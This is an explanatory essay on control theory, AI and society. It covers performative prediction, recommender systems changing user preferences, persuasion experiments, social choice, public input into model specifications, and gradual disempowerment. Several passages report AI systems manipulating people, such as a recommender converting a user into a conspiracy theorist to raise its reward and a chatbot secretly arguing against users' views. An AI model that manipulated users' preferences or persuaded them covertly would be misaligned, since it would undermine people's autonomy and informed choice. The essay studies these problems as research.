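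A stable prediction can be the least accurate one. Suppose depositors believe whatever chance of failure a newspaper gives their bank, and withdraw enough money to make the bank fail with exactly that probability. Every forecast is then correct in the sense that a 50% forecast comes true half the time. But the 50% forecast has an average squared error of 0.25, the largest of any, while forecasts of 0% and 100% have no error. Perdomo proved that forecasts can pass every test of this kind of correctness and still have the largest possible error. The newspaper also cannot use accuracy to choose between a forecast of 0%, which saves the bank, and one of 100%, which destroys it.

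A model can become more accurate by fitting people's behaviour as it is, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call *learning*, or by changing that behaviour to make it easier to predict, which they call *steering*.

In an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues' coin flip, someone has a 60% chance of watching a video. The platform displays the video more prominently when it predicts a higher chance, which adds 0.3 percentage points to the true chance for each point the prediction exceeds 50%. Retraining settles at a prediction of 64.3%, which is correct. But predicting 75% gives a lower squared error, 0.225 instead of 0.230. The prediction is then too high, since the true chance rises only to 67.5%, though the person has become predictable enough that the error still falls. A platform that minimised its long-run prediction error would therefore learn to overstate the chance that the person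 watches.

### Changing what people want

An AI system can also influence people's preferences, so its control input can change the target it is supposed to reach. A heater can close the gap between a room's temperature and the one its occupant prefers only by warming the room, but an assistant that talks to the occupant could also close it by persuading them to prefer a colder room.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whom a recommender system could turn into a conspiracy theorist. By Bob's original preferences, being shown conspiracy theories is worth −100. Once he believes them, each further showing is worth +100 to him. If the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time, influencing him over three steps earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone earns 0. A system that plans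 at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him. Developers do something similar when they train recommender systems to maximise clicks over time, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding whose judgement should count, and found problems with all of them:

| Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | it can pay to convert him |
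| Bob's at the end | it pays even more, because his first objection counts for nothing |
| Bob's at the start | he may be stuck with preferences he would have outgrown |
| that of Bob as he would have become without the system | the system cannot help him do better than that, and may still influence him badly |
| Bob's at each moment, but the system may not alter how his preferences develop | the system may be unable to do anything useful |
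| Bob's now, looking only one step ahead | quick tricks such as clickbait can still pay |
| that of one "correct" Bob | the designer has to decide which Bob is correct |
| every possible Bob's, each of whom must do at least as well as with no system | often only doing nothing qualifies |

Scoring everything by a person's original preferences does not remove every reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant scored by his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

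Limiting how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem in general either. A short limit would protect Bob, because the system benefits from converting him only after three steps. But clickbait benefits the system immediately and loses users' trust only later, so a system that plans further ahead will avoid it. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason.

We also cannot use the mathematics alone to distinguish good influence from bad. If we replace the conspiracy theories with piano lessons that a child dislikes at first and later loves, the numbers can stay the same, but many people would approve of the influence. Somebody has to judge which changes are legitimate, since a designer who forbids all of them would also forbid teaching.

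### Experiments on users' views

The examples so far assume that AI systems can shift people's views and preferences. Several recent experiments measured how much they do.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned American users of the social network X to either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, those who switched were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Their party allegiance and their hostility towards the other party did not change measurably.

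Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and that users kept following them after it was switched off. If this explains the result, someone who tested the algorithm only by turning it off would wrongly conclude that it had no influence. The comparison is imperfect because people who had chosen the chronological feed before the study may differ from those who kept the default.

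Chatbots can be much more persuasive than this, but usually only when the conversation is about the topic itself. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the chatbot began secretly arguing against some participants' existing views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

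| Treatment | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly income (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1 |
| one open conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

The one-point shift was too small to distinguish from zero. The hidden campaign was weak mainly because the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of that group had encountered it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's app. Even then, 40% never encountered it. Velez and colleagues conclude in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots cannot force users into openly persuasive conversations. This is good evidence about assistants that mostly let users choose the subject, but it is less reassuring about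 feeds, which choose what users see.

Persuasion also works outside politics. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short conversations with a persuasive chatbot shifted people's moral values.

A chatbot can also change how much people want to use chatbots, without arguing for anything. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, describe a study run with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25% to 32%, while the share who would choose a person fell from 82% to 77%. The change depended on what they had talked about:

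| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after |
|---|---|---|
| personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| anything they liked | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

Because the researchers assigned the topics at random, the difference between the groups is good evidence that the conversations caused the change. But the study measured stated preferences, not whom people later turned to. If people act on these preferences, the loop reinforces itself, since each personal conversation makes the next one more likely. A company that measured its success by use would count the additional conversations only as improvement.

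### Wiener's doubt and Phillips's rules

People hoped to apply control theory to whole societies almost as soon as it had a general form. In *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener recalled that the anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead had urged him to work on social problems. He thought their hopes were too high. Statistical methods need long runs of data under roughly constant conditions, and societies change too quickly to provide them. The people who collect the data can also affect them, since a study of the stock market, for example, may upset the market.

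AI companies have removed one part of this difficulty, the shortage of data. A large platform can record more human choices in a day than an economist could collect in a lifetime. But the platform is already influencing the people who make those choices, and its updates keep changing the conditions under which they choose.

Economists applied control theory to economies anyway. In *Stabilisation Policy in a Closed Economy* (1954), Bill Phillips, who had trained as an engineer, used a mathematical model of an economy and the three terms of a PID controller to study how a government should adjust its spending after a fall in demand. The model economy responded to these terms much as a heated room would.

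### When people anticipate the controller

Unlike a heated room, people form expectations about policy and act on them. In a 1976 paper, *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Robert Lucas argued that the relationships economists find in past data depend on the policies in force at the time, so they may no longer hold when a government uses them to choose a new policy. Perdomo treats this argument, known as the *Lucas critique*, as part of the problem of performative prediction.

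Suppose unemployment follows this rule, in per cent:

unemployment = 6 − (inflation − expected inflation)

If people have long expected no inflation, past records will have unemployment falling by a point for each point of inflation. A government that wants to cut unemployment from 6% to 4% might therefore aim for 2% inflation. This works until people come to expect 2% inflation, and then unemployment returns to 6%.

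The obvious remedy is to put expectations into the model. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that this is not enough. Suppose the government knows the equation above and wants to minimise

(unemployment − 4)² + inflation²

If it takes people's expectations as given each year, its best choice is

inflation = 1 + 0.5 × expected inflation

When people expect no inflation, the government can reduce the cost from 4 to 2 by choosing 1%. But people then expect 1%, so the government chooses 1.5%, then 1.75%, and inflation settles at 2%. Unemployment is then back at 6%, and the cost is 8. The government would have done better by promising zero inflation and keeping that promise, since the cost would then have been 4. The government's rule for choosing inflation has the same form as the bank's retraining with e = 0.5, and its stable point is bad for a similar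 reason.

Each year's decision is optimal given that year's expectations, but together they make everyone worse off. Kydland and Prescott concluded that optimal control was the wrong tool for economic planning, even if everyone agreed on the goal and policymakers knew exactly what their actions would do. A machine's present state depends on its past and present inputs, whereas people's present decisions also depend on the inputs they expect in the future.

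In one of their examples, a government prefers that nobody build houses on a flood plain and announces that it will not pay for flood defences. But once the houses exist, protecting them is the best decision. Builders know this in advance, so they build. A compulsory wait before companies may use a powerful new AI model could fail the same way. If companies expect the government to waive the wait whenever a valuable model is ready, they will plan as though there were no wait.

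### Why central banks can still steer by feedback

Central banks nevertheless control inflation by feedback, adjusting interest rates to keep it near a target, often 2%. In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a simple rule that described American policy well. It raises the interest rate by 1.5 points for every point that inflation rises, and also adjusts it for how far output is from normal.

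The gain of 1.5 matters because borrowers care about interest after inflation. If inflation rises by 2 points and the bank raises its rate by only 1, borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms, which encourages spending and pushes inflation up further. Raising the rate by 3 points makes borrowing more expensive. In the simplest models, the gain therefore has to be above 1, just as the corrections to a growing deviation had to outpace its growth.

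This is consistent with Lucas and with Kydland and Prescott, because central banks have adopted much of their advice. They announce the inflation target in advance, and many governments have given them legal independence so that politicians cannot easily order a burst of inflation before an election. If people believe the target, their expectations help the controller. Firms that expect 2% inflation raise prices and wages by about that much, which keeps inflation near 2% before the bank does anything. Belief in the target also makes delay less dangerous. Interest rate changes can take a year or more to have their full effect, but inflation moves away from the target more slowly if people expect it to return.

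Central banks also have a fairly simple task compared with other social controllers. Inflation is a single number that a statistics office publishes regularly, and economists broadly agree that higher interest rates lower it. Even so, a central bank's control over inflation can be loose. American consumer-price inflation reached about 9% in mid-2022, and economists still disagree about how much of the later fall was due to higher interest rates and how much to the recovery of supply.

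Few attempts to steer people through AI have the advantages of a central bank targeting inflation. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) describes a field experiment with 9,386 social media users that tested five ways of re-ranking their feeds, four of which aimed to reduce political polarisation. To do this permanently, a platform would need regular surveys to measure polarisation, and a ranking that worked in one election year might not work in the next. Announcing the target might not help either. People can use a central bank's 2% inflation target when they set prices, but they may stop using a feed if they learn it is designed to make them less polarised.

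## Goals that a society has not agreed on

The researchers who re-ranked people's feeds assumed that less polarisation would be an improvement. Many voters would agree, but an activist may think that people ought to be more divided over a serious injustice. In most of the loops so far, a particular person or institution, such as a room's occupant, a developer or a central bank, could set the target. In a society, people may dispute both the target and who is entitled to set it.

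### Uncertainty and indeterminacy

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) distinguishes *normative uncertainty*, where a standard for good behaviour exists but the system has not yet learned it, from *normative indeterminacy*, where the people concerned have no agreed standard for the system to learn. Designers of AI systems often treat the two as one problem.

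Suppose a flat has one tenant, who likes 21 degrees. A program can infer this from how the tenant sets the dial. In a second flat, one tenant wants 18 degrees and the other wants 24, and they have never agreed whose wishes should prevail. If each sets the dial half the time, a program that averages the settings will also arrive at 21, which neither tenant wants, and its statistical confidence in that number will grow as it records more settings.

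Some philosophers would say that there is a right way to weigh the tenants' wishes and we don't know it yet. Dobbe and colleagues call this view *epistemicism* and connect it with attempts to learn preferences from behaviour. It may be true, but it would not help the program much, because the program cannot measure the correct weighting and the tenants would still have to agree on a method for finding it.

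Dobbe and colleagues also use the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that two options can be *on a par*, meaning comparable in importance although neither is better and they are not equal. Suppose a hospital has to choose between software that saves the most lives overall and software that gives every district the same waiting time. If the two were exactly equal in value, a new version of the first that saved one more life per decade would be the better choice, but many people would still find the choice just as hard.

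A cost function cannot represent a *hard choice*, in which neither option is better and a small improvement to one does not settle the matter. Its weights fix how much waiting time counts as much as one life, for example, so when two options tie, any improvement to one makes it the better option. Whoever writes the function has therefore made the choice, perhaps without noticing. Chang thinks a person can resolve a hard choice by committing to one option, which then gives them a reason to prefer it. A population does not have a single will and so cannot commit in this way, which is why Dobbe and colleagues treat hard choices in AI as political.

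They want developers to respond to *dissent*, which they define as deliberate feedback that falls outside the range of earlier inputs and challenges the specification. "The landlord should not control our heating" is dissent, whereas "the room is two degrees too cold" is an ordinary error signal. Engineers usually give little weight to extreme readings because they are likely to come from a faulty sensor. A control loop that handles noise well may therefore filter out dissent unless someone provides a separate channel for it.

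### Rekognition and the four stages of development

In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service, by comparing photos of members of Congress with a database of arrest photos. The service falsely matched 28 members, and about 40% of those were people of colour. The ACLU concluded that police should not use it. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold lower than the company recommended for such a sensitive task.

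A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones. Suppose that a low threshold finds 90 of 100 wanted people and wrongly flags 20 others, while a high one finds 60 and wrongly flags 1. Better data can make these numbers more accurate but cannot determine whether finding 30 more wanted people is worth wrongly flagging 19 more people who are not wanted.

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2020), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier paper with the same main title, followed this dispute through design, training and deployment. The 2021 version has four stages, each with its own dilemma:

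| Stage | Dilemma | Proposed feedback | In the Rekognition dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifying the problem | include everyone affected, or reach a decision | affected groups negotiate the purpose, the roles and how to decide | does "safe" mean honouring contracts with customers or protecting the public? |
| Choosing what the model represents | leave something out, or represent it badly | people challenge the assumptions, and may conclude that nobody should build the system | may the software use any facial signal that makes it more accurate? |
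| Optimising and testing | meet the specification, or work well in real settings | developers test for the concerns of those affected and revise the tests as problems appear | Amazon had common commercial tasks in mind, but the ACLU tried a police task |
| Putting it to use | let people leave (*exit*), or let them object and be heard (*voice*) | an open channel, with regular public replies | a customer can cancel, but a passer-by cannot avoid a police camera |

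Dobbe and colleagues want people to be able both to leave a system (exit) and to have a say in it (voice). If people can only leave, the company's measurements become misleading. Suppose 30 of 100 users object to a system and 20 of them leave. In the next survey, only 10 of the remaining 80 object, so the share of objectors falls from 30% to 12.5% even though the company has changed nothing.

Passers-by could not object by cancelling a contract, but some of them could vote. San Francisco and several other American cities banned their own agencies from using face recognition, and in 2020 Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition. This was dissent in the full sense because the objection was to a use of the system, not just to its threshold.

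The framework is more useful for identifying questions than for answering them. Dobbe and colleagues tell developers to resolve beforehand any indeterminacy that would prevent the system from operating successfully, and to leave the rest to the people affected. But Amazon and the ACLU disagreed about what counted as operating successfully, so they would have had to settle that before applying the rule. The framework also doesn't specify how much dissent should stop a project.

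### Wicked problems

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber had already argued in 1973 that planners could not copy the methods of engineers. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, they called the problems of social policy *wicked*, in contrast to the "tame" problems of mathematics and engineering. Several of the properties they listed deny something that a control engineer normally assumes:

| Property of a wicked problem | Example | What the engineer assumes |
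|---|---|---|
| It has no definitive formulation | poverty may be a lack of income, of skills or of health | the target is known before the design begins |
| It has no stopping rule | planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience | the error can reach zero, or an acceptable level |
| It has no final test | a policy may have further effects for decades | a sensor can show whether the correction worked |
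| It allows no harmless trial | nobody can build a motorway to see how it works and then easily undo it | the designer can tune the controller by trial |
| The same gap has many explanations | street crime may come from too few police or too many guns | the error indicates which correction to make |
| It is essentially unique | a transport plan that suits one city may fail in another | a model fitted to past cases still applies |

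This is a strong argument against trying to calculate the best policy in advance. It is weaker against feedback in general, because the properties come in degrees. A company can try a new default answer on 1% of its users for a week and then withdraw it, which does far less damage than building a motorway through the wrong neighbourhood. Dobbe and colleagues also quote Rittel and Webber's remark that social problems are "only re-solved—over and over again". A thermostat never finishes its work either, but with a wicked problem people also have to keep deciding what the target should be.

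### Voting and welfare rules

Someone who prefers formal methods can try to calculate the target from what individuals want. The best-known obstacle is a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Suppose that a finite group of at least two people rank at least three options. We want a rule that turns every possible combination of their rankings into a group ranking. The group ranking must compare every pair of options, with ties allowed, and must be consistent, so that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Arrow proved that no such rule meets all three of these conditions:

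- **Unanimity:** if everyone ranks A above B, so does the group.
- **Independence:** the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A against B.
- **No dictator:** there is no one person such that, whenever that person ranks one option above another, the group does too.

Majority voting meets these three conditions but can produce an inconsistent ranking. Suppose three equally large groups of users disagree about how an assistant should answer a disputed political question:

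| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | decline | give both sides | give an opinion |
| 2 | give both sides | give an opinion | decline |
| 3 | give an opinion | decline | give both sides |

Suppose two thirds of users prefer that an AI system decline to answer a question rather than give both sides, two thirds prefer giving both sides to giving an opinion, and two thirds prefer giving an opinion to declining. A controller that always moved to whatever a majority preferred to the current setting would cycle through the three forever.

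Arrow's theorem assumes that the rule must work for every possible combination of rankings, but some real disputes are more orderly. If five tenants want 18, 19, 20, 22 and 25 degrees, and each likes a temperature less the further it is from their favourite in either direction, a majority prefers 20 to any other setting. There is usually no such setting once the tenants also vote on a second quantity, such as humidity. In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved, for a standard model in which people vote sincerely, that a suitable series of majority votes can lead from any point to any other unless the voters' wishes happen to balance. Whoever chooses the order of the votes can then steer the group to any outcome, which makes the group controllable in the engineer's sense, with the order of the votes as the input.

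Another approach is to ask people how strongly they feel about each option and add up the answers. This avoids Arrow's theorem because it uses more than rankings, but it requires a common unit, and the behaviour of the neighbours who shared a pump was not enough on its own to establish one. People can also exaggerate their answers.

Sampling does not remove the conflict. *Representative Social Choice* (2024), by Tianyi Qiu of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), considers decisions that involve too many people and issues for anyone to collect every preference. It uses machine learning theory to show how far a decision based on a sample holds for the whole population. It also proves impossibility theorems similar to Arrow's.

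Some voting rules can be better than others despite these theorems, and many actual votes produce no cycle. But somebody has to decide which of Arrow's conditions to give up, and people who expect to lose under one rule have a reason to argue for another.

### An outer loop that revises the target

If nobody can choose the right target once and for all, people can keep revising it. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls it an evolving document with a process for changing individual elements in response to experience and feedback. In control terms, training is an inner loop that moves the model towards the current text, and revision is a slower outer loop that changes the text.

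The outer loop also needs a measure of error and a way to decide what counts as an improvement, so part of the original dispute reappears there. That part may be easier to settle, because people who disagree about an answer can sometimes agree on a fair procedure. The inner loop can interfere with the outer one if a model changes the preferences of the people whose feedback revises its target.

*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes a way to revise a *constitution*, a written set of principles for training a model, without hiding disagreement. Citizens would repeatedly draft, test and refine the constitution, marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. A developer could then train a model to follow the settled provisions firmly and to be more careful with the contested ones. In simulations, the process still worked when half of the citizens were bad actors, provided that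 75% of the deliberative body's members had good intentions. That condition is harder to meet in a real dispute, where each side doubts the other's intentions, than in a simulation, where the programmer sets them.

### A short list of agreed harms

A more modest approach is to leave the disputed goals unspecified and require only that the system avoid outcomes that nearly everyone opposes. This works like a safe set. For example, people with very different ideas of a good society can all support a ban on helping to make nerve gas.

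A list of outcomes has to stay short if everyone must agree to it. Suppose anyone could propose an outcome, and each person would accept 90% of the proposals, independently of the others. Ten people would all accept about 35% of the proposals, and fifty people would all accept only about 0.5%. A shorter list leaves more decisions to whoever runs the system.

People may also agree on the wording of a prohibition but not on its meaning. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), AI agents that each represented a simulated person drafted policies for governing large groups of AI agents. All 1,000 deliberations ended at the earliest permitted round because the agents already agreed. The outcomes varied more when the agents then had to divide a fixed budget among four priorities, such as limits on government surveillance and ownership of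 personal data. Language models may agree more readily than people do, but human committees can also settle on wording that everyone accepts without agreeing on what it means.

### Asking the public

Several companies have asked the public what their models should do. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four answers to each. A reasoning model ranked the same answers using the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

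Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. The company adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. According to the website LLMBase, it clarified the rules on political content but did not adopt proposals to allow erotica or to allow political content tailored to particular audiences. The experiment changed the text of the Spec, but OpenAI did not measure whether a trained model changed as a result. It also did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

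OpenAI had some good reasons for keeping the decision for itself. Participants judged one conversation at a time, so their rankings could not show whether a permissive rule would allow large-scale political manipulation. But OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, so the public has the least influence over the rules that override the others.

The participants also rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10, and could add their own. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published about 15,000 of these criteria in two versions. The full version keeps conflicting criteria. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one person wanted no moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while another wanted the relevant Islamic context. The core version keeps at most four compatible criteria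 per prompt, and includes neither of these. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives among the participants. It is more convenient as a training target, but it leaves out much of what Dobbe and colleagues would call dissent.

Even the full version needs a formula to turn the criteria into a score. Each criterion's weight is its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rate at 4 on average therefore has a weight of 8, while one that a single participant wrote and rated at 10 has a weight of 10. A different root would give the number of raters more or less influence, and the ratings don't determine which root is right. In a follow-up study with 982 people, individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. The scores reflected the group's preferences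 better than those of individuals, matching the combined ranking in about 75% of comparisons.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a model trained on principles collected from about 1,000 Americans. The model showed less bias than a baseline model across nine social dimensions and did equally well on language and mathematics tests. It tended to reframe contentious topics positively instead of refusing to answer. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that this process is a kind of majority rule, since the principles most participants chose also govern the model's answers to people who rejected them.

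Direct participation takes time, so Anthis and colleagues tested whether AI agents could represent people. In their main study, 746 people helped set budgets for AI safety in three ways: by joining a discussion with AI agents, by having an agent interview and speak for them, and by giving their views to a single AI system that decided alone. Most people preferred to take part themselves, but representation closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct discussion. The researchers did not retrain any model on the results. Each person met only AI agents, so the study could not show whether representatives would help people who disagree with one another.

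The agents' influence depended on more than the views they represented. In 5,947 discussions between agents representing simulated people, the final budget was closer to a person's wishes if their agent wrote longer messages, cooperated less, asked for specific numbers or spoke later. An agent based on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than agents based on four other companies' models. If a city set its goals this way, residents who could afford a better model or knew how to instruct their agent might get more of what they wanted.

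### Who sets the target

A control loop that works better gives more power to whoever sets its target. Human institutions are often poor actuators, which sometimes protects people. Suppose an order to arrest peaceful protesters has to pass through five officials, each with a 20% chance of refusing. The order gets through about a third of the time. If obedient AI agents replace the officials, it always gets through. The same replacement would help an elected government whose officials had been obstructing a popular law, so better control is not bad in itself. But it makes the choice of target more important and removes people who could have objected.

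Dobbe and colleagues point out that a few companies control much of AI research and its infrastructure. They want democratic oversight with enough power to act on dissent. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both governments and AI companies. Independence would make it harder for a company to choose the assembly's target. But the assembly would need someone to enforce its decisions, and governments and companies have most of the means to do so. Whoever wrote its agenda would also have some of the power that McKelvey described.

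### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their institutions even if no AI system tried to take power. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because of explicit controls such as votes and consumer choice, and partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI can do these jobs better or more cheaply, competition will push companies and governments to use it, and they will have less reason to respond to the people it replaces.

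For example, suppose a government gets 70% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A strike by workers who earn a tenth of all wages costs it 7% of its revenue. If AI companies come to pay most of the taxes and taxes on wages provide only 10% of revenue, the same strike costs it 1%. Striking has then become a weaker actuator, even though the law on strikes has not changed.

Kulveit and colleagues think that people's losses of influence over the economy, the state and culture would reinforce each other. Companies that no longer depended on workers could use their wealth to influence the state, and a state that depended on those companies would have less reason to resist. Meanwhile, AI systems could produce more of the news and culture from which people learn what to object to. The process might become irreversible, because people would be losing the means to correct the problem as it grew.

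Critics reply that if AI systems reliably did what their users wanted, people could ask them for advice, see the danger coming and use their votes and property to prevent it. A gradual process should also leave time for this. Kulveit and colleagues answer that understanding the danger may not be enough. A company or country that kept people in their jobs could lose to one that did not, so each might continue a process that all would prefer to stop.

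It is also unclear how much institutions serve people because they need their work or taxes. Modern states spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work but can still vote. The closest historical comparison is with states funded by oil instead of taxes, and the evidence on those is mixed. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to hinder democracy, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked changes within countries over time and found in 2011 that it generally does not. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is. This suggests that strong institutions can last when a state depends less on its citizens' taxes, although Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its army, courts and hospitals.

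No state has yet been able to do without its people in all these roles at once, so there is no historical precedent for what would happen. A cautious society could deliberately keep some of the dependence, for example by requiring by law that a human officer consent to any arrest. The law would protect people only while officers were free to refuse and the government could not easily replace them.
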